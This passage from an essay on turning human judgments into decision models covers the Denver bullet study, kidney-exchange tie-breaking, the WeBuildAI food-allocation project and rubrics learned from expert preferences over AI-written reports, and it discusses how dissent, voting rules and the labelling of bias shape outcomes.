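The real study ended in much the same way. Hammond and Adelman identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one, was less likely to cause serious injury and threatened bystanders less. The police department and the city council accepted it, and the police began using it. The separation mattered because it revealed an option that both sides had reason to prefer to the existing bullet, even though they disagreed about how much injuries should count. While arguing over the hollow-point bullet, they had treated better stopping power and worse injuries as if they always came together.

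Giving the three criteria equal weight was still a choice. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so in practice two of the three weights went to nearly the same quantity. An official who wanted stopping power to count as much as safety would have needed to give it half the weight rather than a third.

Adelman later concluded more generally that policy makers should be responsible for judgments about what ought to happen, and technical experts for judgments about what will happen. Researchers can model both kinds of judgment, combine them openly, and show everyone what follows from each. In practice, the two sometimes overlap. An expert who rates the risk of "serious" injury has to decide what counts as serious, and an adviser who drops some options as impractical before officials see them has already made part of the decision.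 This overlap would have been easy to miss in Denver if the experts had drawn up the list of effects themselves.

### Kidneys and donated food

Rachel Freedman and colleagues, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), modelled choices by members of the public. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, so there has to be a way to choose between them.

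Freedman and colleagues first asked people which characteristics of patients ought to count. They then had nearly 300 online participants choose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age (30 or 70), in how much they drank before becoming ill, and in whether they had another health problem. A Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use for AI answers, turned these choices into a score for each of the eight types of patient. The computer used the scores only to break ties, so they never reduced the number of transplants. Because each type had its own score, the method didn't have to assume that people add up the characteristics. But this works only with very few characteristics, since ten yes-or-no characteristics would make 1,024 types.

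Using the scores only to break ties is a sensible precaution in case the model is wrong. The scores still matter, because in simulations the types of patients with low scores went without a kidney more often. The participants chose between patients but didn't evaluate the finished algorithm, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have accepted that result.

The scores also mix facts with values, as the arguments about the Denver bullets did. Someone who picks the 30-year-old may expect the kidney to last longer in a younger patient, or may think young people have a stronger claim to it whatever their prospects. Similarly, some participants may have thought heavy drinkers would damage the new kidney, while others may have blamed them for being ill. Doctors could estimate how much each patient would benefit, and the public could then say how much that benefit should count.

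Min Kyung Lee and colleagues gave participants a larger role in *WeBuildAI* (2019), a project with a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff had different priorities for who should get a donation, such as short drives or poverty in the area. The researchers trained a separate model on each participant's choices between pairs of possible recipients. Participants could also write down their own rule, compare it with the model and decide which represented them better.

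When a donation arrived, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the rankings counted as votes. Participants were generally confident that their models represented their beliefs. This is better evidence of acceptance than the Harvard or kidney studies provide, although the group was small and had put a lot of time into the project. Feeling represented by a model also doesn't prove that the model is right, since many of the Plymouth doctors failed to pick out their own policies from a set of charts. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been allocating food.

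### What happens to the people who disagree

Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's choices before fitting their model, so the model may describe a policy that nobody holds. If 60 percent of people always favour the younger patient and the rest think age is irrelevant, the pooled scores will show a moderate preference for youth. They would look much the same if everyone had a moderate preference.

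Lee and colleagues kept the models separate until the vote, which they counted with the Borda rule. With three possible recipients, each model gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. Suppose three models rank the recipients X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, Z, X. Then X gets six points, Y gets seven and Z gets two. Y wins because no model ranked it last, even though most ranked X first. Another voting rule would have picked X. Keeping people's models separate leaves a record of who lost and by how much, but someone still has to choose between such outcomes.

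A method that learns written scoring rules from people's choices can easily lose the record of their disagreements. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used such a method on long reports by AI systems that search the web. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided which report counted as better. In 42 percent of the comparisons one of the three experts dissented, but the training data recorded only the winner.

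Lv and colleagues then trained a language model to write a rubric for each question, which was a list of weighted criteria with descriptions. A second language model scored both reports on every criterion, and each report's total was the weighted average of its scores. The reward for a rubric was +1 if the report the experts preferred got the higher total and −1 if it didn't. The reward could be higher if another model judged the rubric relevant and coherent. After many rounds of training, the first model's rubrics were more likely to rank the two reports as the experts had.

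The table shows how often each rubric agreed with the majority on comparisons that Lv and colleagues set aside. Guessing would agree half the time.

| Source of the rubric | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| One general rubric for every question | 48.8% |
| GPT-5, asked to write a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Trained model, rewarded only by a language model's opinion of the rubric | 61.5% |
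| Trained model, rewarded only for matching the experts | 64.8% |
| Trained model, rewarded for both | 65.7% |

The test used about a tenth of the comparisons, so the gap between the last two rows could easily be chance, but learning from the experts' choices does seem to have helped, by about five points over GPT-5. The general rubric may have done poorly because Lv and colleagues kept only the best two reports for each question, so qualities that separate good reports from bad ones may not have varied much within a pair.

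Lv and colleagues compare the 65.7 percent with the 71.4 percent of the time that two experts agreed with each other, which they treat as a practical upper limit. The limit could be much higher. If the experts split at random on some pairs and always agreed on the rest, no model could match the majority much more than 71 percent of the time. But if, on every pair, each expert had an 83 percent chance of choosing the more popular report, two experts would still agree about 71 percent of the time, and a model that always chose the more popular report would match the majority of three on 92 percent of pairs. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be on pairs that a model could predict.

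Either kind of limit treats dissent as noise. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life, where people are more likely to want different things from a report. An expert who is regularly outvoted on the arts may be applying a consistent criterion that the others don't share, and a single rubric for everyone will leave that criterion out.

The experts' choices also don't validate the individual items in a rubric. Lv and colleagues tested whether the total scores put reports in the right order, which a rubric could do even if it included some criteria that no expert applied. It is also unclear how well the rubrics measure quality once a system is trained to score well on them. When Lv and colleagues used them to train a system that writes reports, it scored 49.3 on a standard test, compared with 43.4 when trained with GPT-5's rubrics and 41.8 without this training.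 But language models awarded those scores, and the evidence would be stronger if the sixteen experts had also compared the new reports and preferred them.

### Who decides what counts as bias

At Harvard, files from certain minority applicants used to carry a bright green sticker. King and colleagues had it removed, hid the same information in the computer program until the scoring was over, and asked members to ignore race, gender and field of study where they could. University policy then required a second list, on which the department admitted any minority applicant who seemed likely to finish the degree. (By that standard, it would have admitted 200 to 300 students a year from the whole pool.)

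A model fitted to the final decisions would probably have given minority status a positive weight. That weight would have come from the university's policy, so whether to keep it was a question for the university and the law. Someone who knew nothing about the policy might have mistaken the weight for a bias of the committee's and deleted it, or for one of the committee's preferences and copied it.

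People who build models often decide by themselves which human criteria to adopt, as when researchers reversed a thousand votes against AI systems that had refused harmful requests. Few people would object to that change, but it helps to say whether a correction fixes a factual mistake, such as underestimating older patients' risk, or overrules a value, such as giving less weight to those patients' benefit. The hospital or the public has to decide whether doctors may act on such a value, and calling it a bias makes that decision look like a technical fix.

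People shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether their own criteria are adopted, since they have past decisions to defend. Applicants, patients and defendants bear the consequences, but they rarely appear in the data except as cases. *WeBuildAI* included the organisations that received the donated food. Someone still had to choose which groups would take part and how many votes each would get, and the participants thought the charity's staff should have the largest share.

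Even if people agreed on the criteria, they would still have to choose a cut-off. In a 1996 book on social policy, Hammond argued that any yes-or-no rule makes two kinds of mistake when the outcome is uncertain, and that these mistakes will favour one group over another. A bail rule with acceptable weights still needs a level of risk above which people are jailed. If the court copies the rule from its judges' past decisions, it also copies their view of how many people it is worth jailing unnecessarily to prevent one missed hearing.
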